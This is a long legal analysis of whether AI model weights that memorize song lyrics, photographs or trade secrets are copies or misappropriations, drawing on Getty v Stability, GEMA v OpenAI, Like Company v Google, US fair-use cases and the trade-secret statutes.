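Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in London. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about generated images after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. That left secondary infringement as the main copyright claim.

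This part of British law comes close to making possession itself unlawful. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes copyright if it imports, possesses or deals in an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The classic example is a shipment of pirated DVDs.

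Stability argued that an article must be a physical object. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this, because the act treats electronic storage as copying and courts have to apply it to technology that Parliament didn't foresee. Weights downloaded to a British computer can therefore be an article.

The claim failed because the weights were not an "infringing copy". Getty argued that they were one because Stability had copied photographs to make them, whether or not any photograph remained in the weights. The judge held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. She considered an earlier case about chips that let PlayStation owners play pirated games. The court in that case had treated the console's memory as an infringing copy for the short time it held the game's data. Training on Getty's photographs had changed Stable Diffusion's weights, but the weights had never held the photographs,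 even briefly.

Getty had not argued that the weights contained copies of its photographs, so the judge didn't have to weigh competing evidence about memorization, and her ruling is about weights that store no copy. Getty did win a small part of its trademark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty-style watermarks on the images they generated. The model probably learned the watermark so well because the same mark appears on a huge number of pictures.

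Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty then asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. The appeal reached the court in November 2026. If the court accepts Getty's original argument, British law would be stricter than the Munich ruling, because a model could be an infringing copy due to how its developer made it, even if nobody could recover any protected work from its weights. Llama was trained on Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but barely memorized it, so Kadrey would then have an argument in Britain that he wouldn't have in Munich.

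### How far the rulings conflict

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Evidence about the weights | ChatGPT gave the lyrics in answer to simple questions | Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs |
| Legal question | Is a memorized lyric a reproduction? | Is a model made abroad an infringing copy? |
| Answer | Yes, and the mining exception does not cover it | No, because the weights store no copy |

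The Freelance overstates the conflict between the Suno and English rulings when it writes that the first directly contradicts the second. The Suno court found copies in one model, and the English court found none in a different model. The English ruling also doesn't show that image models never memorize pictures. Researchers had already recovered the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from Stable Diffusion, but Getty's claim did not depend on that photograph.

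The English and Munich courts seem to disagree about what weights are. The English judge described them as the product of patterns the model had learned, which is close to OpenAI's description in Munich. The Munich court thought that learned patterns could also be a fixed copy if the model reproduced a lyric from them. An English court with evidence like GEMA's would have to decide whether weights that reproduce a lyric also "store" it. The songwriter would have a good argument, because the British statute defines copying as reproducing a work in any material form, including storing it electronically in any medium.

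The disagreement is sharper within Germany. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores only relationships between fragments of words, but the Munich court found whole lyrics in the same kind of model. Both positions could in theory stand, because privacy and copyright law apply different tests. But the authority based its claim on a technical description of the weights that is difficult to reconcile with a chatbot that reproduces the lyrics of nine songs.

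### The scholars' dispute over memorization

Scholars disagreed before the Munich judgment about whether model weights are a copy. Verfassungsblog noted in July 2025 that models don't store text the way a hard drive does, but can reproduce training content exactly when prompted. Cooper and Grimmelmann had already concluded that, under US law, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues only that training may involve reproduction under Article 2.

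The Munich judgment drew strong criticism. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court misunderstood machine learning and wrongly labeled memorization as reproduction. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, describes memorization as a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive and examines whether it should count as reproduction.

Copyright law has treated digital files as copies for decades, even though nobody can perceive a lyric by looking at a hard disk. That nobody can perceive one by looking at model weights is therefore a weak objection to calling the weights a copy. A stronger objection is that the weights encode the lyric probabilistically. An MP3 player gives the same song each time, but a language model might give the lyric in nine tries out of ten, or in one try out of a million.

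*Lost in (incidental) memorization* makes two technical arguments. The first is that a model doesn't keep each work in a particular place. Memorized text emerges from many parameters that the model also uses for language in general, so the ability to reproduce a work doesn't prove that the model stores it in any relevant sense. This description of how models work is accurate, but it also applies to some extent to ordinary compressed files. A program that compresses a thousand lyrics together may store a common phrase once and refer back to it wherever it recurs. The archive still contains each song, even though the song's words are scattered through the data for other songs.

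The other argument is about how much a model can store. The post cites a 2025 estimate by Morris and colleagues that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could then memorize roughly 450 megabytes, while its training data might run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, so it can't be a copy of everything its developer trained it on. But a lyric of 2,000 characters is about two kilobytes of plain text, and 450 megabytes would hold more than 200,000 of them, so the estimate is consistent with a model having memorized nine songs.

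Critics of the judgment make a stronger point when they ask how far its theory extends. A language model gives some probability, however small, to every possible text, including lyrics nobody has written yet. If a model counted as a copy of everything it could output, every model would infringe every copyright. The Munich court didn't have to set a limit, because ChatGPT produced the lyrics on request. A court will need to set one when the weights detectably encode a passage but the model has, say, a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it. Calling that a copy stretches the word. A sensible test might be whether someone could recover the work with realistic effort and without supplying most of it themselves. Article 2 contains no such test, so the courts would have to develop one.

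The consequences of treating weights as copies are also disputed. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, which a group of copyright scholars submitted in the pending Court of Justice case, warns that a rash decision could lead to a licensing economy in which mostly non-European multinationals offer AI systems as a service, while the problems of creators' consent and pay remain unsolved. A rule that weights are copies could push developers further toward offering models as a service, because a developer who publishes an open-weight model would be supplying a copy of every memorized work with each download. This is a serious argument for lawmakers to consider when they write exceptions, but it has less bearing on whether a lyric that can be recovered from a model is a reproduction under the current directive.

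### Like Company v Google

Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of Article 2 for the whole EU. Its first generative AI case, described in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), began with a news article. In July 2023, a Hungarian website owned by Like Company reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to keep freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article. The answer described a 25-meter pool and critics' objections, neither of which appeared in the article.

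Like Company sued in Budapest, and the Hungarian court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The claim rests on an EU right that lets press publishers control the online use of their publications. Like Company confirmed at the hearing that it was not claiming copyright in the articles.

On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), published his proposed answers. He considers the two training questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). According to the Court's press release, his reasons are that nothing shows Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication in any event (CJEU, 2026, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal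 de Justicia*).

Szpunar discusses training anyway, to assist the Court, but warns that his views on these hypothetical matters will sometimes be provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. According to the press release, he thinks the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits. Developers must have lawful access, so they can't use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or get around technical protections. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which parts of a website to leave alone, as an opt-out, and thinks that even a clause in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

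A rule that developers may train on protected works does not by itself decide whether they may keep a model from which those works can be recovered. The Munich court also accepted the exception for training, but still found infringement in the memorized lyrics. Szpunar's opinion discusses the trained model in its hypothetical part, so the Court can decide Like Company's claim without ruling on the model. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they can leave the status of weights for another case.

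The rest of the opinion concerns text from outside the weights. When a user asks a question, Gemini can search the web, retrieve an article and write its answer from that. Szpunar thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer follows the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably doesn't meet the test, and that Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly license any article they leave freely accessible.

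His view of who is responsible for the chatbot's answers could matter more to a company that filters them. He considers the provider liable if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has failed to take appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Good suppression would therefore help a provider defend itself, at least against claims about what its chatbot tells users.

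The opinion does not bind the Court, though the judges follow most such opinions. According to AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026), a judgment should come within about six months of the opinion, which would mean by May 2027. Cornelißen notes that the Court has not set a date.

### The blocked lyric

Suppose the company in the example keeps its hosted model on a server in Munich, and a simple request would produce the lyric if the filter were off. Under the GEMA ruling, the weights contain a reproduction even with the filter on. The court treated the copy in the model and the copy in the answer as two infringements, so the filter removes only the claim about outputs, because no customer receives the words. Blocking the answer doesn't excuse the copy in the weights, even if the company points out that the court inferred memorization from answers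 ordinary users could get.

The songwriter's main difficulty would be proof. GEMA only had to type questions into ChatGPT, but the filter would keep the lyric out of any answer the songwriter received. German law allows a rightholder who can show a sufficient probability of infringement to demand an inspection. An expert with access to the weights could then compare how the model processes the lyric with how it processes songs released after training. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary that lists a well-known lyrics site would help the songwriter meet the standard for an inspection, though it wouldn't prove that the model had memorized anything.

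The mining exception might still protect the company's earlier copying of the lyric into its training data, depending partly on where it found the lyric. Hundreds of websites carry the song, some of them probably without a license. In Szpunar's view, the company may not collect from obviously illegal sources, but many lyrics sites look legitimate. Opting out is also hard for the songwriter, because each website's owner controls its robots.txt file. A reservation on the songwriter's own site does not stop a crawler from copying the lyric from other sites, and it is uncertain whether the reservation would legally cover those copies.

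The filter may create another copyright problem. If it checks replies against a stored text of the lyric, the company has a second copy, and this one is plainly readable. The company could get a license or argue that comparing texts is a form of mining. It could also store only fingerprints of short word sequences, like the list that Ippolito and colleagues built. Even the fingerprints might count as a copy under the Munich court's reasoning, because someone who knows the opening words could rebuild the lyric by testing every possible next word against the list and keeping the one that matches.

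In the United Kingdom the result would depend on where the company trained the model and where it keeps the weights. If it trained the model there, it copied the lyric there with no commercial mining exception to rely on, and the songwriter could sue over that copying directly. If it trained the model abroad and British customers use it only through a foreign server, they receive replies but not the weights, so it seems that no one has imported an article. But a British business that downloads an open-weight model has brought an article into the country, and proof that the weights reproduce the lyric would supply what was missing in Getty's case.

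The business would also have to know, or have reason to believe, that the weights were an infringing copy. A small firm that downloads a popular model may not know which songs it can reproduce. The developer would have more difficulty claiming ignorance if it had tested the model, found that it produced the lyric and built the filter in response. A filter that blocks every song in a licensing catalog as a precaution would be much weaker evidence of knowledge, since it would block the lyric even if the model had never learned it.

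## Copyright in the United States: fixed copies, ease of extraction and fair use

If the songwriter sued in California instead of Munich, much would depend on the word "copy". The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it in copies. Section 101 defines a copy as a physical object in which the work is "fixed" by any method known when Congress passed the act or "later developed". People must be able to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work from the object, either directly or with a machine. The work is fixed if its embodiment is stable enough to allow this for more than a "transitory duration".

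As of late August 2026, Lemley and Cooper knew of no American court that had decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a work the model memorized. A federal appeals court ruled on AI training the following month, but it decided other questions. Lawyers therefore have to work from the definition of a copy and from older cases about player pianos, video games and a garden.

### How weights fit the definition

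Weights easily meet parts of the definition of a copy. The drive that stores them is a material object, and they stay the same after training. It doesn't matter that nobody can read a lyric in them, because the current definition expressly allows a work to be perceived with the help of a machine. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the paper rolls in player pianos were not copies of the music, because people don't read them the way they read sheet music, but Congress brought the rolls under copyright the next year.

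The difficult part is embodiment, which requires the object to hold the work, not just be able to produce it. Microsoft Word can produce every Harry Potter novel, but Lemley and Cooper point out that the user would have to type the novel in first. A model that recites a lyric when someone names the song is clearly different from Word, but a model that recites it once in a thousand tries is harder to classify.

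The wording of the Copyright Act can't settle this, partly because of a drafting mistake. Section 101 treats a work as fixed only when its embodiment is made "by or under the authority of the author". Under a literal reading, no unauthorized copy could infringe. Courts have ignored the problem, and Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges may have to rely on the law's purpose instead.

### Memorized works as copies

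Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of any work it has memorized. They read the legal definition of a copy as functional, so an object is a copy if people can get enough of the work out of it. A drive that holds the film *Barbie* in a lower resolution and a different file format, alongside many other works, is still a copy of *Barbie*. For the same reason, a model from which someone can reconstruct a substantial part of a lyric would be a copy of the lyric, even if nobody can say which weights encode it.

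They also rely on the words "later developed". Scholars recently used scanning and machine learning to read papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius buried in 79 CE. The scrolls had been copies of their texts all along, although nobody could read them for centuries. Similarly, a model might already be a copy of a novel that researchers will only learn to extract in 2030. On this view, the failure of today's extraction methods wouldn't prove that the company's model is not a copy.

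A possible counterargument comes from section 503 of the act, which lets courts impound infringing copies and separately lists molds, film negatives, master tapes and other articles used to make copies. A model might belong in the second group and so not be a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that the listed articles are copies too, since no court would let a seller of pirated photographs escape liability by selling negatives. This is a good answer if the weights hold the lyric as completely as a negative holds a photograph, which is disputed.

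The US Copyright Office supported a similar view in its 2025 report on AI training. As Lemley and Cooper summarize it, the Office reasoned that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. They object that the Office cited no case for this, and its reports don't bind courts. The Office's reasoning also doesn't address the hard cases. A loaded die, for example, is a fixed object with fixed odds, but it would be strange to say that its next roll is fixed in it.

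### Works that come out differently each time

Lemley and Cooper looked for precedents on works that vary from one occasion to the next. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a garden was too changeable to count as fixed, so copyright did not protect it. They think the court went too far, because people can plan a garden and reproduce it from a blueprint. The case also applies poorly to a model, because only its output varies and its weights don't change.

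Video games are a closer comparison. Two players never produce quite the same sequence of images, but courts in the 1980s still treated a game's display as fixed because so much of it recurs in every session. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the court went further and found that files a company had sold with new levels for a game infringed the game's copyright. The files contained none of the game's artwork, only instructions that made the game assemble its own images into new scenes.

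A songwriter could use *Micro Star* to argue that instructions for producing a protected work can infringe even if they look nothing like it. Lemley and Cooper see two differences between a game and an AI model. A game can only combine images stored in it in an ordinary, fixed form. The infringement in these cases was also in what appeared on the screen, so courts didn't have to decide whether the new scenes already existed inside the game. *No Man's Sky*, which generates planets as players reach them, would be a better comparison. Nobody has litigated the point, but Lemley and Cooper expect a court to say that a planet no player has visited isn't yet fixed in the game.

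They predict from these cases that courts will find a copy only where the work is easy to extract. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B would contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, because a short prompt reliably produces almost all of it, but not of *Sandman Slim*, which thousands of attempts failed to produce.

It is harder to say whether a model contains a copy of a work that takes hundreds or thousands of tries to extract. If one try in a thousand produces the text, the other 999 produce something else. Lemley and Cooper argue that nobody would say those 999 texts were already stored in the model. If every text a model could generate counted as stored, a file that fits on one computer would hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They think it would be inconsistent to treat the one infringing text differently, and say such a model holds the ingredients of the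 book but not the book itself.

They also give the best reply to this argument. The memorized text might have a probability of one in a thousand, and each alternative one in a hundred million. The memorized text would then be 100,000 times as likely as any alternative, and only training on the work could explain that. Beam search, which looks for the most probable text, might return it every time. So whether extraction is a matter of luck can depend on the decoding procedure.

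The table applies both articles to the lyric in the example model.

| What happens with the filter off | Cooper and Grimmelmann | Lemley and Cooper |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request produces the lyric | Copy | Probably a copy |
| About one try in a thousand produces it | Copy | Probably not a copy, unless another decoding procedure produces it reliably |
| Only a comparison with unseen lyrics shows that the weights encode it | Copy if any method, even a future one, could reconstruct it | Not a copy |

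Cooper co-wrote both articles. The later one separates the technical finding that a model has memorized a text from the legal finding that the model is a copy of it, and it doesn't withdraw the earlier article's account of memorization. It discloses that Lemley has represented the defendants in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. The prediction hardly favors Meta, though, since it would make Llama 3.1 70B a copy of a Harry Potter novel.

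Under the ease-of-extraction test, a model that wasn't a copy might become one when a researcher publishes a better extraction method, even though its weights haven't changed. Cooper and Grimmelmann avoid this odd result because, on their view, the model was a copy all along and the new method only revealed it. But their approach leaves developers at legal risk from extraction methods that don't exist yet. The ease-of-extraction test at least gives a court something it can check at trial.

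Lemley and Cooper call their prediction unsatisfying as policy. They would prefer a rule based on whether the model generates infringing output. Congress could create such a rule by deleting the word "reproduced" from the definition, so that only copies that reach people would count. They are wary of asking for this because lobbyists might use the opportunity to make the act worse.

### Liability for a copy nobody reads

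If the weights are a copy of the lyric, the company needs a defense even if its filter has never failed. American courts have generally refused to limit copyright to copies that communicate something to an audience. Copyright protects unpublished letters, for example, and in 2007 an appeals court considered damages for copies of software that nobody had used.

Each copy of the weights would be another copy of the lyric. A hosted model may be on hundreds of the company's own servers, while an open-weight model may be on thousands of servers belonging to other people. A dentist's office that downloaded an open-weight model to sort invoices would have copied the lyric too. Direct infringement in the United States doesn't require knowledge, unlike infringement under the British rule on importing and possessing infringing articles, although a defendant's innocence can reduce the damages. Lemley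 and Cooper see no good policy reason for open-weight developers to face more liability merely because of how they distribute their models, but they think a strict application of the law leads to that result.

Part of a work, such as a verse, counts as a copy if it contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. Models also often memorize copyright notices, because the same wording appears in so many books, but that wording isn't protected.

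The filter could help the company under the de minimis doctrine, which excuses trivial copying. Courts have applied it to artworks that appear briefly and out of focus in the background of a film, even when the whole work was visible, because ordinary viewers wouldn't notice them. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a copy nobody can practically get out of a model might be trivial in the same sense. They acknowledge that this would extend the doctrine, and cite an empirical study that found the defense usually fails. It would also be a strange result for a popular song, because the company would have copied the whole lyric and would be relying on its own decision to hide it.

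The company might also argue that nobody chose to keep the lyric. Direct infringement requires a volitional act, and memorization is a side effect of training. Lemley and Cooper mention this possibility but don't predict that it would succeed. The argument gets weaker once the company tests the model, finds the lyric and decides to keep using the same weights.

### Why training alone doesn't make a model a derivative work

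Some early plaintiffs tried to avoid the question of what the weights contain by relying on copyright owners' right to control derivative works, such as translations and film adaptations. Artists suing Stability AI and authors suing Meta argued that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data because it could not function without that data.

Judges rejected this theory in both *Andersen* and *Kadrey* in 2023, and Vince Chhabria, the *Kadrey* judge, called it "nonsensical". Like an infringing copy, a derivative work has to be substantially similar to protected expression in the original. A film of a novel retains its plot and characters, but a list of numbers that can't reproduce any recognizable part of the novel contains nothing to compare with the novel.

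The artists later amended their complaint, alleging that Stable Diffusion contains compressed copies of their works and quoting a 2022 boast by Stability AI's former chief executive that the company had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. In August 2024 the judge in *Andersen* let the amended claim proceed. He accepted that a model might contain a work as a mathematical representation, and that this unusual form was no reason to dismiss the claim. At that early stage he had to assume that the artists' allegations were true, so he made no finding that the model contained copies. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* listed the case among those in which the parties were due to file decisive motions in 2026.

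The songwriter therefore has to show that the model retained the lyric, not just that the lyric was in the training data.

### Fair use of the copy inside the model

A copy in the weights would still be lawful if it were a fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. A use with a new purpose, which courts call transformative, is more likely to be fair. Cooper and Grimmelmann think that if courts excuse a memorized copy, they should do so through fair use, not by denying that the copy exists.

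*Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) is probably the company's best precedent. Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. For his ruling, he assumed, as the authors claimed, that Anthropic's models had retained compressed copies of their books. Anthropic filtered Claude's output, and the authors didn't claim that any infringing text had reached users.

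These facts are very close to those of the blocked lyric. But Alsup was deciding whether Anthropic could copy books to train its models. He didn't analyze whether the finished weights were separate copies that needed their own justification. He also indicated that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. The parties settled, so no appeals court will review his reasoning.

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Chhabria also ruled for the developer, Meta, in *Kadrey*, but his opinion was much less favorable to AI developers. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he considered the use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors had to win decisively on market harm, of which they had no evidence. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes the decision as holding that such training is usually not fair use and that Meta won because of the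 plaintiffs' poor lawyering.

Chhabria also found that Llama would not produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract them. His ruling therefore gives little guidance on a model that can recite a whole work. J. K. Rowling, who was not a plaintiff, would have much better evidence if she sued over Llama 3.1 70B.

The two judges disagreed about market harm. Chhabria thought that a flood of AI-written books could hurt authors even if none of the books copied theirs. The Copyright Office takes a similar view, but Lemley and Cooper say this view contradicts earlier cases, which treated competition from non-infringing works as legitimate. If Chhabria is right, the songwriter could cite competition from AI-written songs as market harm, and a filter on her lyric would not reduce that harm.

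ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search engine on questions derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

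ROSS's search engine only showed users passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. ROSS lost even though its product didn't output the headnotes, so keeping protected text from users doesn't guarantee that training on it is fair use. But the court stressed that the system was not generative AI, and a general chatbot doesn't substitute for a song the way ROSS substituted for Westlaw. The ruling would count more against the company if it had trained its model to write lyrics for sale.

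None of these decisions settles whether fair use covers a lyric that remains in the weights. Lemley and Cooper argue that if a latent copy only influences how the model writes new text, it is probably transformative for the same reason training is. But they note that the finished model, unlike the training dataset, is usually a commercial product. This difference favors the songwriter, because the Supreme Court gave commercial purpose more weight in a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince.

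She could also argue that keeping the whole lyric takes more than the company's purpose requires, since a model can learn how songs rhyme without being able to recite hers. The company would answer that it can't train a useful model without some memorization, and Lemley and Cooper agree that eliminating all of it doesn't seem possible. This answer is weaker for a song on hundreds of websites than for an obscure text the company had no reason to expect in the weights, because the company could have removed most of the song's duplicates before training.

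### The blocked lyric in an American court

If a plain request would produce the lyric with the filter off, Cooper and Grimmelmann would call the weights a copy, and so would the Copyright Office. Lemley and Cooper's test would probably give the same answer, since it concerns how easily people can get the work out of the model, and the filter isn't part of the model. The differences between the three views would matter more if the lyric came out only once in a thousand tries.

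For the hosted model, the outcome would then depend on fair use. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a filter doesn't excuse a copy in the weights, but in the United States it supports the argument that the copy doesn't harm the market for the song. The company would have to show that the filter works, including against near-copies. It would also have to explain where it got the lyric, because *Bartz* shows that a judge can approve the training and still condemn how a developer acquired or stored the works.

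A pending case about song lyrics may clarify some of this. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO have asked for a ruling that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that training on the lyrics is fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics in the output (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

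At hearings in October 2026, the judge first seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defense, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing that month, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which kinds of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She could rule on both training and outputs without deciding whether Claude's weights are a copy of any song.

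The company would have a weaker defense if it had published the weights. It could still argue that it trained the model for a transformative purpose. But it would have given the public a file that lets anyone get the lyric with a plain request, and it could no longer rely on the filter or on the kind of security that helped Google defend its book scans. Someone who downloaded the file and used it only to sort invoices would have a decent fair use argument for that use, but someone who used it to run a lyrics website would not.

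## Trade secrets, professional secrecy and classified information

Copyright doesn't protect the manufacturer's curing temperature, because 214 °C is a fact. The manufacturer has to rely on the law of confidential information, which doesn't let anyone own a temperature outright. A competitor may use and even advertise the figure if it finds it by experiment, but it breaks the law if it bribes a factory worker for the figure, even if it never tells anyone.

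Liability depends on how people got the information, whether they had permission to have it, and what they do with it. A lawyer who opens a file that her firm has closed to her breaks the rules even if she tells no one, and so does an officer who reads a secret report he doesn't need for his work. An output filter therefore prevents only unauthorized disclosure, not unauthorized access or use.

### Acquiring a secret by training on it

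The main civil statute on trade secrets in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It covers information that is valuable because it is secret, that is protected by reasonable measures, and that competitors can't readily find out by proper means. The information can be stored in any form, so a model's weights can hold a trade secret just as a notebook can. Acquiring, disclosing or using the secret can each be misappropriation.

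Acquiring a trade secret is unlawful if the acquirer knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or a breach of a duty of secrecy. The company in the example acquired the temperature when its crawler copied the leaked document, before training began, so this claim doesn't depend on whether the weights later encoded the figure. The manufacturer would have difficulty proving that the company knew about the leak, because the crawler collected billions of pages and nobody at the company read this one. A "confidential" stamp on every page might give a company reason to know, and so might a host site notorious for publishing stolen files. No court seems to have decided how the "reason to know" standard applies to documents that a company's software copied but no person there read.

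It is hard to establish that a company knowingly obtained or used confidential information, even when people rather than a model carried it. In June 2026 a California judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI without leave to amend. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

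The manufacturer can remove this difficulty by writing to the company. Once the company knows an employee leaked the document in breach of a duty, any later use or disclosure can be misappropriation. The act is more lenient about accidents. If the manufacturer had put the document online by mistake, the company would be liable only if it learned of the mistake before a "material change" in its position. A company that had already spent a hundred million dollars on training would argue that its position had changed.

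The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, has similar rules. A third party acquires a secret unlawfully if it knew, or ought to have known, that the secret came directly or indirectly from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully. The directive also bans unauthorized copying of files under the owner's control that contain the secret or "from which the trade secret can be deduced". The leaked copy was on someone else's website, so this ban fits the leaker better than the company.

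It would fit the theft of a model very well. Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes its own model on its process documents, and a departing engineer copies the weights without permission. The engineer has unlawfully acquired every secret that can be deduced from the weights, even without querying the model.

Both laws allow independent discovery. A model that inferred 214 °C from published research on similar coatings would not have acquired the manufacturer's secret, so finding the figure in the weights is not enough on its own to prove misappropriation.

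### Using a secret without stating it

Neither text defines "use". The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, counts any exploitation likely to injure the owner or enrich the defendant as use. Training a general chatbot on the leaked document is a commercial activity, but one page among billions adds almost nothing to the chatbot, so a court might find no enrichment. A startup that fine-tuned a model on 300 leaked process documents and sold advice on coatings would have a much weaker defense, even if its model never quoted a number.

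A model could also use the temperature without stating it. If a competitor connected the model to the software that controls a factory oven and asked it to reduce defects, the model could set the oven to 214 °C. The competitor would get better coatings without seeing the figure, and a filter that checks only written replies would have nothing to block. The manufacturer would lose its advantage even though the competitor would not be liable until it had reason to know where the setting came from.

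The directive comes closest to a rule against possession in its provision on "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed secret. Storing such goods in order to sell them is an unlawful use of the secret if the trader knew or ought to have known about that unlawful conduct. It is uncertain whether a downloadable model counts as goods, and a general model probably doesn't benefit significantly from a single temperature. The competitor's coated parts would fit the definition better.

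People who received a secret legitimately can still misuse it by going beyond the agreed purpose. A repair contractor may need the temperature to service the oven. If its contract limits use of the information to that job, the contractor breaches the contract when it trains a model on its service records.

Proving use of a trade secret is difficult, as the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Developers can't fully explain how particular inputs shape their models' outputs, so a plaintiff struggles to allege that a particular stolen file contributed to a particular capability. The manufacturer is better off than most plaintiffs because its secret is a specific number, which an auditor can test for. An auditor would have nothing similar to test for if the stolen secret were a method for cleaning training data.

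### Disclosure and mere retention

If asking the model directly would reveal the temperature, publishing the weights would disclose it, since anyone who downloaded them could ask. It is less clear that publication would disclose a figure that only a probe could pick out from a shortlist.

Suppose instead that the company keeps the model on its own servers, the filter works and nobody benefits from the figure. Neither the American civil statute nor the directive prohibits possession alone. In this respect trade secret law is more lenient than both the GDPR, which regulates storage, and the Munich court's reading of copyright. The manufacturer would have to challenge the original acquisition, or argue that selling access to the model as a whole uses everything in it.

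Possessing a trade secret is a federal crime if the possessor knows that someone stole it, intends to convert it to the benefit of someone other than the owner, and is aware that the owner will be harmed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). A company that scraped the document unknowingly lacks that state of mind, but one that found the temperature in an audit and then marketed the model to coating firms might have it.

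A model's silence also affects the deadline for suing. The owner has three years from when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Continuing misappropriation counts as a single claim, so the deadline doesn't restart each day the weights remain on a server. A court might have to decide whether reasonable diligence requires a manufacturer to test chatbots for its own secrets. Such tests can reveal the secret, because an employee who types "do we cure at 214 °C?" into a hosted model sends that temperature to the model's provider.

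The location of training matters less here than in Getty's British copyright case, because the American act covers conduct abroad if the offender is an American company or if someone committed an act in the United States in furtherance of the offense.

### Whether a secret survives in a model that others can query

An owner who is careless with a trade secret can lose it. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Risk Exiting a One-Way Door* distinguishes leaks through training data from leaks through routine use of AI tools, which are often informal and undocumented. It recommends controls on what employees can enter and a plan for responding to leaks, because these may be nearly impossible to undo. A manufacturer that lets its engineers paste process sheets into a consumer chatbot will find it hard to show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret.

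The law firm Troutman (2025) warns that an owner can also forfeit secrecy through the output of its own public-facing model, if that model was trained on internal data. If the manufacturer's customer service chatbot told visitors the curing temperature, the manufacturer itself would be responsible for the disclosure. Lawyers quoted in Mayer Brown's *Trade Secrets Emerge as Path for Cos. to Protect AI Works* recommend confidentiality terms, restricted access, monitoring and careful selection of training data. Leaving the temperature out of the chatbot's training data is surely the easiest of these measures.

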